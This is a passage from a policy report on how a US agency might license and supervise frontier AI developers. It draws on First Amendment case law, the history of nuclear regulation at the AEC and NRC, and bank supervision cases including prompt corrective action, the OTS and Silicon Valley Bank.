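Licensing also raises a First Amendment objection, because American courts distrust any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The dispute is mainly about a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing rule that covered his encryption program, and federal courts held that the program's source code was protected speech. Mark and Scher note that the case does not bind other courts and that it concerned code used to exchange ideas in academic research.

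In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) extends First Amendment protection to what models produce. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a company choosing training data and guardrails is making editorial decisions like those of a publisher. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, to such regulations. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

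The best reply is that a safety rule restricts weights because of what they can do. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights or can read them. It compares a safety law to a ban on fires in a dry season, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. Courts usually apply a milder test to such rules, which requires an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech.

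That reply works better for a model that breaks into networks than for one that explains how to make a biological weapon, because an explanation is text that a person reads. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could pass even the hardest test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

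Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but advises Congress to build speech protections into any licensing system. Mark and Scher list four such protections: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last would defeat much of the purpose of licensing, which is to put that burden on the applicant. Congress could avoid this requirement only if courts agreed that the licensing rule did not depend on the content of speech. Sunstein's hesitation about licensing therefore has a legal basis as well as a political one. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to federal regulation of models whose weights anyone can download.

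Companies can also challenge disclosure requirements in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Confidential reports to a commission would probably be easier to defend, because companies would not have to address the public.

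### The example model before the commission

Sunstein does not say in his notes whether the commission would cover the example model, so the commission would have to settle that in its own rules. If those rules covered the model and required a report every three months, a report filed just before the two months of internal use began might be the last until release day. A duty to report dangerous test results within a few days would close that gap.

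Once the commission knew that the model could attack networks unaided, it could issue an emergency order, using the developer's tests as evidence. The developer could ask a court to lift the order but probably could not demand a jury, since the order would not be a fine. If the developer defied the order, the commission could assess a penalty and then wait for a trial. With $20 billion in annual revenue, the developer might treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. It might also persuade the President to dismiss the commissioners before they voted.

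### Substitutes for independence

Congress probably cannot prevent such a dismissal, but it can make dismissal less useful. Fixed terms alone do little, because they require a new Senate vote on each seat when its term ends but still let the President end a term early. Sunstein suggests that a President might publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Breaking the promise would hurt the President politically, but no court could enforce it, and the next President would not have made it.

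Requiring written reasons for a dismissal is also a weak protection. Federal law requires a President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

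Written reasons for the commission's own decisions would do more, because courts can overturn an agency decision that the evidence does not support. A commission that cleared a model to please the White House would have to explain why the test results justified it. Court review is less useful when a commission does nothing, since judges rarely order an agency to enforce the law. Congress could set firm deadlines for decisions, which courts are more willing to enforce. Regular reports to Congress, with any dissenting commissioner's views attached, would help expose inaction, but this would make a difference only if members of Congress were willing to respond.

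Voting rules could also limit what a President gains from dismissing commissioners. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring minimum attendance and supermajority votes, but warns that these rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting. If a licence needed four votes out of five seats, a President who dismissed two opponents could not get a model approved until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. An emergency order should need fewer votes, or two empty seats and one reluctant member could leave a dangerous model running.

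Fees from AI companies would make the commission self-funding, like the consumer bureau, whose funding the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But Vought's refusal to draw that money shows that self-funding does not protect an agency whose head wants to shrink it. Fees could also make the commission dependent on the few companies it regulates, so Congress should set the fee formula in law so that neither side can negotiate it.

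Congress might also put an expiry date on the commission's strongest powers. In *Slaughter*, Justice Gorsuch warned that a President would probably veto any bill taking back regulatory power, so Congress would need a supermajority to pass it. If the power to suspend models lapsed after five years, a President who wanted to keep it would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

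## Nuclear regulators: permission before building and inspectors on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the closest American model for a body that would license frontier AI. Nobody in the United States may build or run a commercial nuclear power plant without its approval, and its inspectors work at every plant. The NRC replaced the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and which Congress abolished in 1974. President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's members in 2025.

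### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology. In 1954 it opened the field to private companies and made the AEC responsible for making weapons, encouraging a commercial industry and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, by the NRC's historian (Walker, 2000), traces the 1954 law largely to a fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. One AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Another warned in 1955 that the new technology could be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

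The two jobs soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run safely there. The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency only if the committee kept it secret. The AEC's chairman had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, but required the company to settle the safety questions before operating the plant. In 1966 a fault in the cooling system melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing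 Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026).

Congress responded to the Detroit case in 1957 by making the advisers' reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. The congressional committee's staff considered a separate regulator but advised against creating one, mainly because they thought it would struggle to recruit qualified people.

In 1971 the AEC was secretive again, trying to keep experimental results from the public and Congress while it wrote interim rules. Experiments on a small model core had suggested that emergency cooling water might never reach an overheating reactor, because about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break that had let the ordinary coolant escape. The result was not conclusive, since the model differed in many ways from a real reactor. The news came out despite the AEC's efforts, and the agency had to hold 135 days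 of hearings.

Utilities, by contrast, complained about delays. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970 because the caseload had grown sixfold while the staff had grown by only half. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would license plants faster. By then, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

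The NRC took over the AEC's licensing and rule-making and gained new duties, including greater responsibility for nuclear exports and for protecting nuclear material from theft. Research and promotion went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC's five commissioners had the final say on safety, whereas the AEC's leaders could overrule their regulatory staff for the sake of development. But in 1979 a presidential commission still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices" at the NRC. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would start with the same problem.

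### From construction permit to operating licence

The 1954 law set up a two-step licensing procedure. Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* estimates that 98 per cent of the nuclear plants now operating in the United States went through it.

A company first applies for a construction permit. It submits a safety analysis report, which describes the design and the site, assesses hypothetical accidents and explains which features would prevent them or limit the damage. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, staff then check that the application is complete, hold a public meeting near the site and compare the design with the regulations. They also examine the earthquake risk, the surrounding population, the emergency plans and the company's technical competence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards makes its own review, and the law requires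 a public hearing before the NRC grants the permit.

Once the design is final, the company applies for an operating licence with a second, fuller safety analysis report that includes its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again. This time there is a hearing only if someone with a stake in the outcome asks for one.

At both steps, the company has to prove that the plant is safe enough, but not that an accident is impossible. The AEC asked for "reasonable assurance" that a plant could run without undue risk to the public, and the NRC still uses that phrase. In principle, an applicant who leaves an important question open gets no permit, but the Detroit reactor got one because the AEC let the company answer later.

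Allowing construction to start before every question is answered is useful when a technology is new, but it puts pressure on the second decision, whether to grant an operating licence. By then the company may have spent billions of dollars, and a regulator who finds a fault must demand expensive changes or leave a finished plant idle. The rules may also change during construction. The first of the two reactors at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania went from construction permit to operating licence in six years. The second took thirteen years. It got its permit in 1974 and was still unfinished when the NRC tightened its rules in 1979.

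In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which authorises construction and sets the conditions for operation. The applicant supplies nearly all the design detail at the start, along with a list of inspections and tests and the results needed to pass them. After construction, the NRC checks that the plant has met these criteria before letting it operate. Opponents can get a hearing at this late stage only if they show that the plant has failed or will fail to meet the criteria. A company can also have a standard design certified for 15 years and reuse it in later applications. This saves time only if the company knows almost exactly what it is going to build.

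### Inspectors who stay

A licence does little for safety if nobody checks how the plant runs. NRC inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the sites, according to the congressional auditors' report *Is It Working*. In 1974 the AEC began a trial in which two inspectors each worked near the reactors they oversaw, and in 1978 the NRC began posting permanent resident inspectors. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year sped up the programme. By 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

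In 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety complaints from employees. If they find a serious problem, they tell the operator and their own managers, and the managers decide whether to take enforcement action. The NRC limits inspectors to seven years at any one plant and discourages them from socialising with its staff, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

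The Three Mile Island accident, in Pennsylvania in March 1979, began with a minor fault. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the signs and reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation got out because the containment building held. The NRC and the industry had mostly prepared for a break in a large pipe and paid less attention to small faults that operators might make worse.

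Afterwards the NRC introduced stricter training and tests for operators, demanded better emergency plans and issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It also set up an office to collect and study operating data from every plant. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it.

The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, but the stricter oversight was not always well aimed. In a 1994 study that utilities commissioned, 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed said the NRC had retaliated against them for not going along with its requests. In 1997 congressional auditors made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. A senator then threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third. In 2000 the NRC adopted a system that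 grades each problem by its importance to safety and adjusts the response accordingly. The industry praised the change, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC.

### Too lenient: Davis-Besse and Fukushima

The new system did not prevent a dangerous lapse at Davis-Besse two years later. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators to check the lids of their reactor vessels for cracks, which could let corrosive cooling water leak out. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by 31 December. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. In March workers found that boric acid from a leak had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water.

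The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. NRC officials had also informally required absolute proof of danger before they would close the plant, when the company should have had to give reasonable assurance that it was safe. Resident inspectors had worked at Davis-Besse throughout the years of leakage without recognising the damage. The plant stayed shut for two years, and in 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest until then.

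Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was still part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences assumed a height of about 6 metres. The company asked for further studies and did not build a higher wall. It reported the figure to the agency on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

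A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made. It found that the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power, but had not made the company act. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with an independent commission. That removed the conflict of interest, although the Davis-Besse case suggests that an independent regulator can also give too much weight to a company's costs.

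### Too slow: NuScale and the push for deadlines

Excessive caution is harder to measure, because nobody investigates a reactor that a company decided not to build. NuScale, an Oregon company, gives some idea of the money and time that approval can take. At the end of 2016 it applied to have the design of a small reactor certified. By its own account, it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing the application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. NRC staff finished the safety review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023.

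By then NuScale wanted to sell a version that produced 77 megawatts instead of 50, which needed a new approval. The NRC granted it in May 2025, after less than two years of review. But NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities based in Utah, had cancelled its project in 2023 because of rising costs, so faster licensing alone might not have saved the project.

New rules also take years. A law that took effect in 2019 required the NRC to create a licensing process suited to unusual reactor designs, and the agency did not finish it until March 2026. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with overwhelming support from both parties, was meant to speed up the agency's work. It made hiring easier and lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors. In 2025 these developers paid $148 per hour of staff time, less than half the normal rate. The Act also required the NRC to revise its mission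 statement to say that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 went further. It required the NRC to set deadlines of at most 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and 12 months for deciding whether to keep an old one running. Caps on fees would enforce the deadlines by limiting what the NRC could bill a company for a slow review. The order also required the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months. According to the order, the agency had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the risks of other energy sources.

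Some reviews have become faster. In December 2025 the NRC staff finished the safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. It took about 18 months instead of the 27 first scheduled, although most of that work was under way or planned before the order. Rewriting the rules has taken longer. The NRC did not propose its main licensing overhaul until July 2026. The proposal is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the first major reactor rule under the order became final in October 2026, a month before the order's 18-month deadline. The rule lets applicants use test results from government demonstration reactors, but they must still show that their own plant complies and identify any differences that could affect safety.

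In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision. They asked whether the NRC had assessed the combined effect on safety, and objected in particular to a plan to drop the rule that plants keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing, but they too warn that sweeping changes could slow the agency down and lose the public's trust. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the job Congress took away from nuclear regulators in 1974.

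It is too early to tell whether the deadlines have made reactors less safe, because the plants now under review will not run for years. But the deadlines do make it harder for staff to keep asking questions. If important questions remain open after 18 months, the NRC should refuse the application, because the applicant bears the burden of proof, but commissioners who fear dismissal may hesitate to do so.

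### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons and treaties, but a group of newer ones covers how the NRC and similar agencies regulate nuclear safety in their own countries.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI is built by a few companies at large sites. The data centres used to train the most capable models are expensive and hard to hide, so an agency could keep inspectors at each company, where they would see models while the company was using them internally. Proposals to put government evaluators inside AI companies use the same idea. The inspectors would need access to test results, computing records and employees, because walking around a data centre would teach them little about a model.

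The stakes may also be similar. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, partly because an accident in either field could cost more than the usual forms of compensation can cover. In 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, so Congress agreed that the government would add $500 million. Critics object that nuclear weapons have central control and clear physical limits, which AI lacks. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that its comparison is with civilian power stations. That answers the point about central control, since private companies run most American plants, but not the point about physical limits, which power stations also have.

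A scaling gate could also follow reactor licensing, with one permission to train a model and another to release it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would introduce the first permission gradually. Developers would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which uses the NRC as one of its three regulatory models, would require a safety case for a model's release before development starts.

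That requirement would be harder to meet for AI. Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its plans, and the safety analysis report relies on those calculations. Nobody can do that for an untrained model, which is the greatest difference between the two technologies. An early safety case could therefore cover precautions, such as security and points at which to stop and test, in more detail than the model itself. Nuclear specialists also have doubts about safety cases for AI that their own industry might use. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) suggests that it will be hard to provide the certainty that nuclear applications require with traditional safety cases.

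The difference is smaller for the reactors of 1956. The AEC then had too little operating experience to write general standards for every part of a reactor, so it judged each application separately. It gave provisional permission and demanded more evidence before a reactor could operate. An AI agency could likewise allow training up to a certain amount of computing, test the unfinished model and then decide whether the company may continue. It would face the same temptation as the AEC, which found it easier to assume that the safety questions would have good answers than to delay a project it wanted to succeed.

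Copying is a harder problem because the NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but no agency can recall copies of a model's weights. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, propose controlling AI chips much as governments control uranium. They concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The closest parallel is probably the theft of nuclear fuel, which the NRC tries to prevent with security rules for plants and shipments. An AI agency would have to require strong security before training began, because an operating licence would not restrain somebody with a stolen copy.

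AI companies also release products much faster. Under a combined licence, the NRC gives notice at least 180 days before a plant is due to load fuel, six times as long as the example model's developer has allowed before release. NuScale's certified design was out of date by the time its certification took effect, and an AI model would be obsolete far sooner. An agency could save time by approving a developer's safety procedures once and then reviewing only what had changed in each model, much as reactor applicants under the October 2026 rule explain how their plant differs from a demonstration. But a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, so the agency would still have to repeat the main safety tests.

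Hatz answers such objections by arguing that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to study the NRC but not to copy it, and most of the writers in this part of the review recommend adapting the model. Stein and colleagues, for example, suggest that private auditors could check a company's governance and security under public oversight, while government staff evaluate the models where safety is most at stake.

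Incident reporting needs less adaptation for AI. Ortega, whose work Hatz also covers, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. If the NRC had circulated a clear warning about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, the operators at Three Mile Island might have recognised that their own valve was stuck. An AI agency could collect and share such warnings before anyone agrees on how to license a model.

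## Financial regulators: permanent examination and automatic triggers

Bank regulators approve a company and then watch how it does business, whereas the NRC approves a plant and the FDA approves a drug. An American bank needs a charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury. Once chartered, the bank can usually offer a new kind of loan without prior approval. In return, its supervisors can examine any part of the business at any time.

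The OCC keeps resident examiners at the largest national banks. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks, assigns a dedicated team to each large one. The team meets managers regularly, reads internal risk reports and runs the same examination at several banks to compare them. Supervisors also give each bank confidential ratings, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), on qualities such as management and liquidity, meaning the ability to pay depositors promptly.

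When examiners find a fault, they usually begin with a letter. A "matter requiring attention" gives the bank a reasonable time to correct the fault, while a "matter requiring immediate attention" is urgent. Examiners may make a matter urgent if the bank is slow to correct it, according to a supervisory letter that the Federal Reserve (2023) later made public. If letters fail, supervisors can negotiate a private agreement or issue a formal order. To issue an order, they must show an unsafe practice or a breach of the rules, but not a crime. The bank can contest the order before an administrative judge and then in federal court.

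Examiners with these powers inside an AI company, like the NRC's resident inspectors, could have read the example model's test results during the two months of internal deployment. Their agency would not have to decide whether each updated model was a new product.

### Prompt corrective action

Such powers are useful only if supervisors are willing to use them. In the 1980s American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Many made riskier loans instead, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a rule that imposes predetermined restrictions as a bank's capital falls and gives officials less discretion to delay. Its aim, under the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section, is to solve banks' problems at "the least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance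 fund.

Capital is what would be left for a bank's owners if it sold its assets at their recorded value and paid everything it owed. It absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The rule compares capital with all of a bank's assets, and also with its assets weighted by risk, so that a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The main thresholds are:

| Category | Capital as a share of all assets | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets |
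|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 10% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to just under 5% | 8% to just under 10% |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Below 8% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 6% |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Not used |

A bank falls into the lowest category that any of its ratios indicates. For example, a hypothetical bank with $10 billion in assets and $600 million in capital, or 6 per cent, loses $150 million on property loans. Its capital falls to about 4.6 per cent of its assets, which makes it only adequately capitalised. It now needs permission from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, to take deposits through brokers. Brokers can bring in money quickly but may move it just as quickly.

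Another $100 million of losses brings the ratio to 3.6 per cent, which makes the bank undercapitalised. It may not pay dividends, and it has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not increase its total assets, open a branch or enter a new line of business.

The bank then loses another $80 million, which reduces its ratio to 2.8 per cent and makes it significantly undercapitalised. The regulator must choose from a list of harsher measures, including making the bank sell shares, forcing it to merge and dismissing its managers. Senior managers cannot receive a bonus or a pay rise without approval.

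A final loss of $90 million leaves the bank with $180 million of capital on paper, or 1.9 per cent of its assets. It is now critically undercapitalised, and the regulator has 90 days to close it and hand it to a receiver, unless the regulator and the FDIC agree that another action would work better. Congress wanted banks closed this early because a failing bank's assets usually sell for less than their recorded value, and the remaining capital helps to cover the difference.

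The rule leaves regulators some judgement. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), a chapter of its manual for examiners, separates mandatory actions from discretionary ones. The rule also has a mixed record. In 2011 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that every bank that had gone through the process and failed since 2008 had cost the insurance fund money. These losses, as a share of the banks' assets, were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. One reason is that capital falls late, since a bank may not record a loss until well after its loans have gone bad.

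### What a scaling gate would have to measure

The limit on an undercapitalised bank's growth is the closest working precedent for a scaling gate. A bank whose capital falls below a level set in advance must stop growing until an official accepts its plan to restore capital, and nobody has to prove first that the bank is dangerous. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose model can attack computer networks unaided might have to wait for the regulator to accept its safeguards before training a larger model.

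The threshold for an automatic trigger would be hard to set for AI. Banks calculate capital in dollars under shared accounting rules and report it every quarter. American regulators began setting numerical minimums in the early 1980s, and a group of rich countries agreed on a common standard in 1988, so Congress had an accepted measure to use in 1991. AI developers mostly set their own safety thresholds. ARI, an advocacy group, says that the three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

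Training compute is the obvious substitute, but it measures only size, as a bank's total assets do. A capital ratio compares a bank's protection against losses with its size, so a large bank with plenty of capital can pass while a small, weak one fails. An equivalent for AI would compare a developer's safeguards with its models' capabilities, but nobody has a common unit for the two. Compute may also be losing its value as a measure of capability. Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that developers can no longer rely on scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and warns of serious consequences for rules that assume they can.

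### Stress tests

Supervisors also look for weaknesses before losses occur. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve models a severe recession, estimates how much each large bank would lose in it and uses the result to set how much capital the bank must hold. This resembles a pre-deployment test of an AI system, except that the consequence of a poor result is fixed in advance.

Both kinds of test can miss a danger their designers did not expect. The severe scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates close to zero, but the real danger to banks that year came from rising rates.

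### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress created in 1989 to oversee savings institutions that mainly lend for housing, had a financial reason to be lenient. Its funding came from fees on the firms it supervised, and a firm that disliked its supervisor could leave by changing its charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the OTS in March 2007.

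The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but that the office had not made the bank correct them. The office's director had called the bank a "constituent". The office had also resisted the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank more closely, even though the FDIC would have to pay if it failed. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 with about $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

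The office also undermined prompt corrective action, whose automatic triggers depended on capital figures that an official could still alter. In May 2008 one of the office's regional directors let IndyMac, a Californian thrift, count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. On paper this kept IndyMac well capitalised, so it could go on taking brokered deposits without needing permission. It failed that July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

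Congress abolished the office in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among other regulators. An AI agency funded by a handful of developers would face similar pressure, especially if they could choose between supervisors. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law and bind every frontier developer. No company could leave for a more lenient supervisor, although the industry might still capture the body.

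### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve acted too late on Silicon Valley Bank, even though it did not depend on the bank for fees. The bank served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

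On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two sums together were about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review says that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Twelve were urgent. About a dozen concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. From 2020 onwards, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled that risk, but they issued only advisory comments until November 2022.

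The bank also failed its own liquidity stress tests repeatedly from July 2022. Its managers responded partly by choosing less cautious assumptions. The shortfall broke a federal regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted that it was merely "operational" and kept the bank's liquidity rating at satisfactory. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its management, and the draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

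The review gives several reasons for the delay. Examiners in San Francisco sought agreement from staff in Washington before lowering a rating. The bank's earlier good ratings made a sudden downgrade look unreasonable. Staff also said that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting.

In 2018 the Federal Reserve had also raised the threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed closer scrutiny of the bank by at least three years. When the bank crossed the new threshold in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20, and the new team needed time to learn the business. Even then, the bank's first official stress test was not due until 2024. A compute threshold could create the same sudden jump in oversight if an AI agency ignored developers until they reached it.

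Prompt corrective action did not help. The rules let the bank exclude unrealised losses on its bonds when calculating its capital, so it counted as well capitalised until it failed. The rules in force before 2019 would have required it to deduct $1.9 billion of those losses.

In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced the *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Bowman, 2026). The consultants she had hired concluded that staff knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners had thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Bowman said the looser rules had not caused the delays. Before the findings came out, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee had suggested that the review might be meant to shift blame away from deregulation that Bowman had voted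 for. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report.

The two reviews conflict less than this dispute suggests, because their explanations cover different problems. Examiners' timidity can explain why a warning took seven months to write, and the looser rules explain why the bank could hold about 9 per cent fewer liquid assets in December 2022 than the old rules would have required.

A 2011 study of 35 earlier bank failures, which the Federal Reserve cites, had already found the same pattern. Many examiners saw the main risks but did not make the banks act in time. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), supervisors had drifted into something like management consulting and should concentrate on the risks that can make a bank fail. The list of 31 findings supports that criticism.

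The bank's chief executive also sat on the board of its supervisor, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The 2023 review left this out, according to *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026). Directors of these regional banks do not supervise anyone, so the connection is weak evidence of why examiners were slow.

Examination teams must now report every month on any problem where they were unsure whether to act. Bowman has meanwhile cut the supervision division by about 30 per cent. An AI agency could go further and set a deadline for each urgent finding. If a developer had not corrected the fault after, say, 60 days, it would lose the right to start new training runs unless a senior official signed an exception. This would work like prompt corrective action without needing a measure like capital, and examiners would no longer find it easiest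 to delay. They might respond by labelling fewer findings urgent, so someone outside the team would have to check their labels.

### Supervising companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best-known case for treating AI developers like banks. They would make the company, not the model, the trigger for regulation. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They think five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

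They give two main reasons. The first is that compute thresholds miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The count is also open to dispute, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. A developer could also arrange its work to stay just below the threshold.

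The second reason is that some dangers come from the company. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish its safety committee. No test of a model would reveal any of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. They consider AI developers closer to banks, because companies keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

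Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions as it made them. The law would not have to define what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the other duties should be, with options ranging from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

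A company might try to avoid supervision by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking law already treats firms under common control as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, this would be easy to spot. A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they argue that the leading companies would still need their own supervision. A compute threshold would have the same problem if small models became dangerous.

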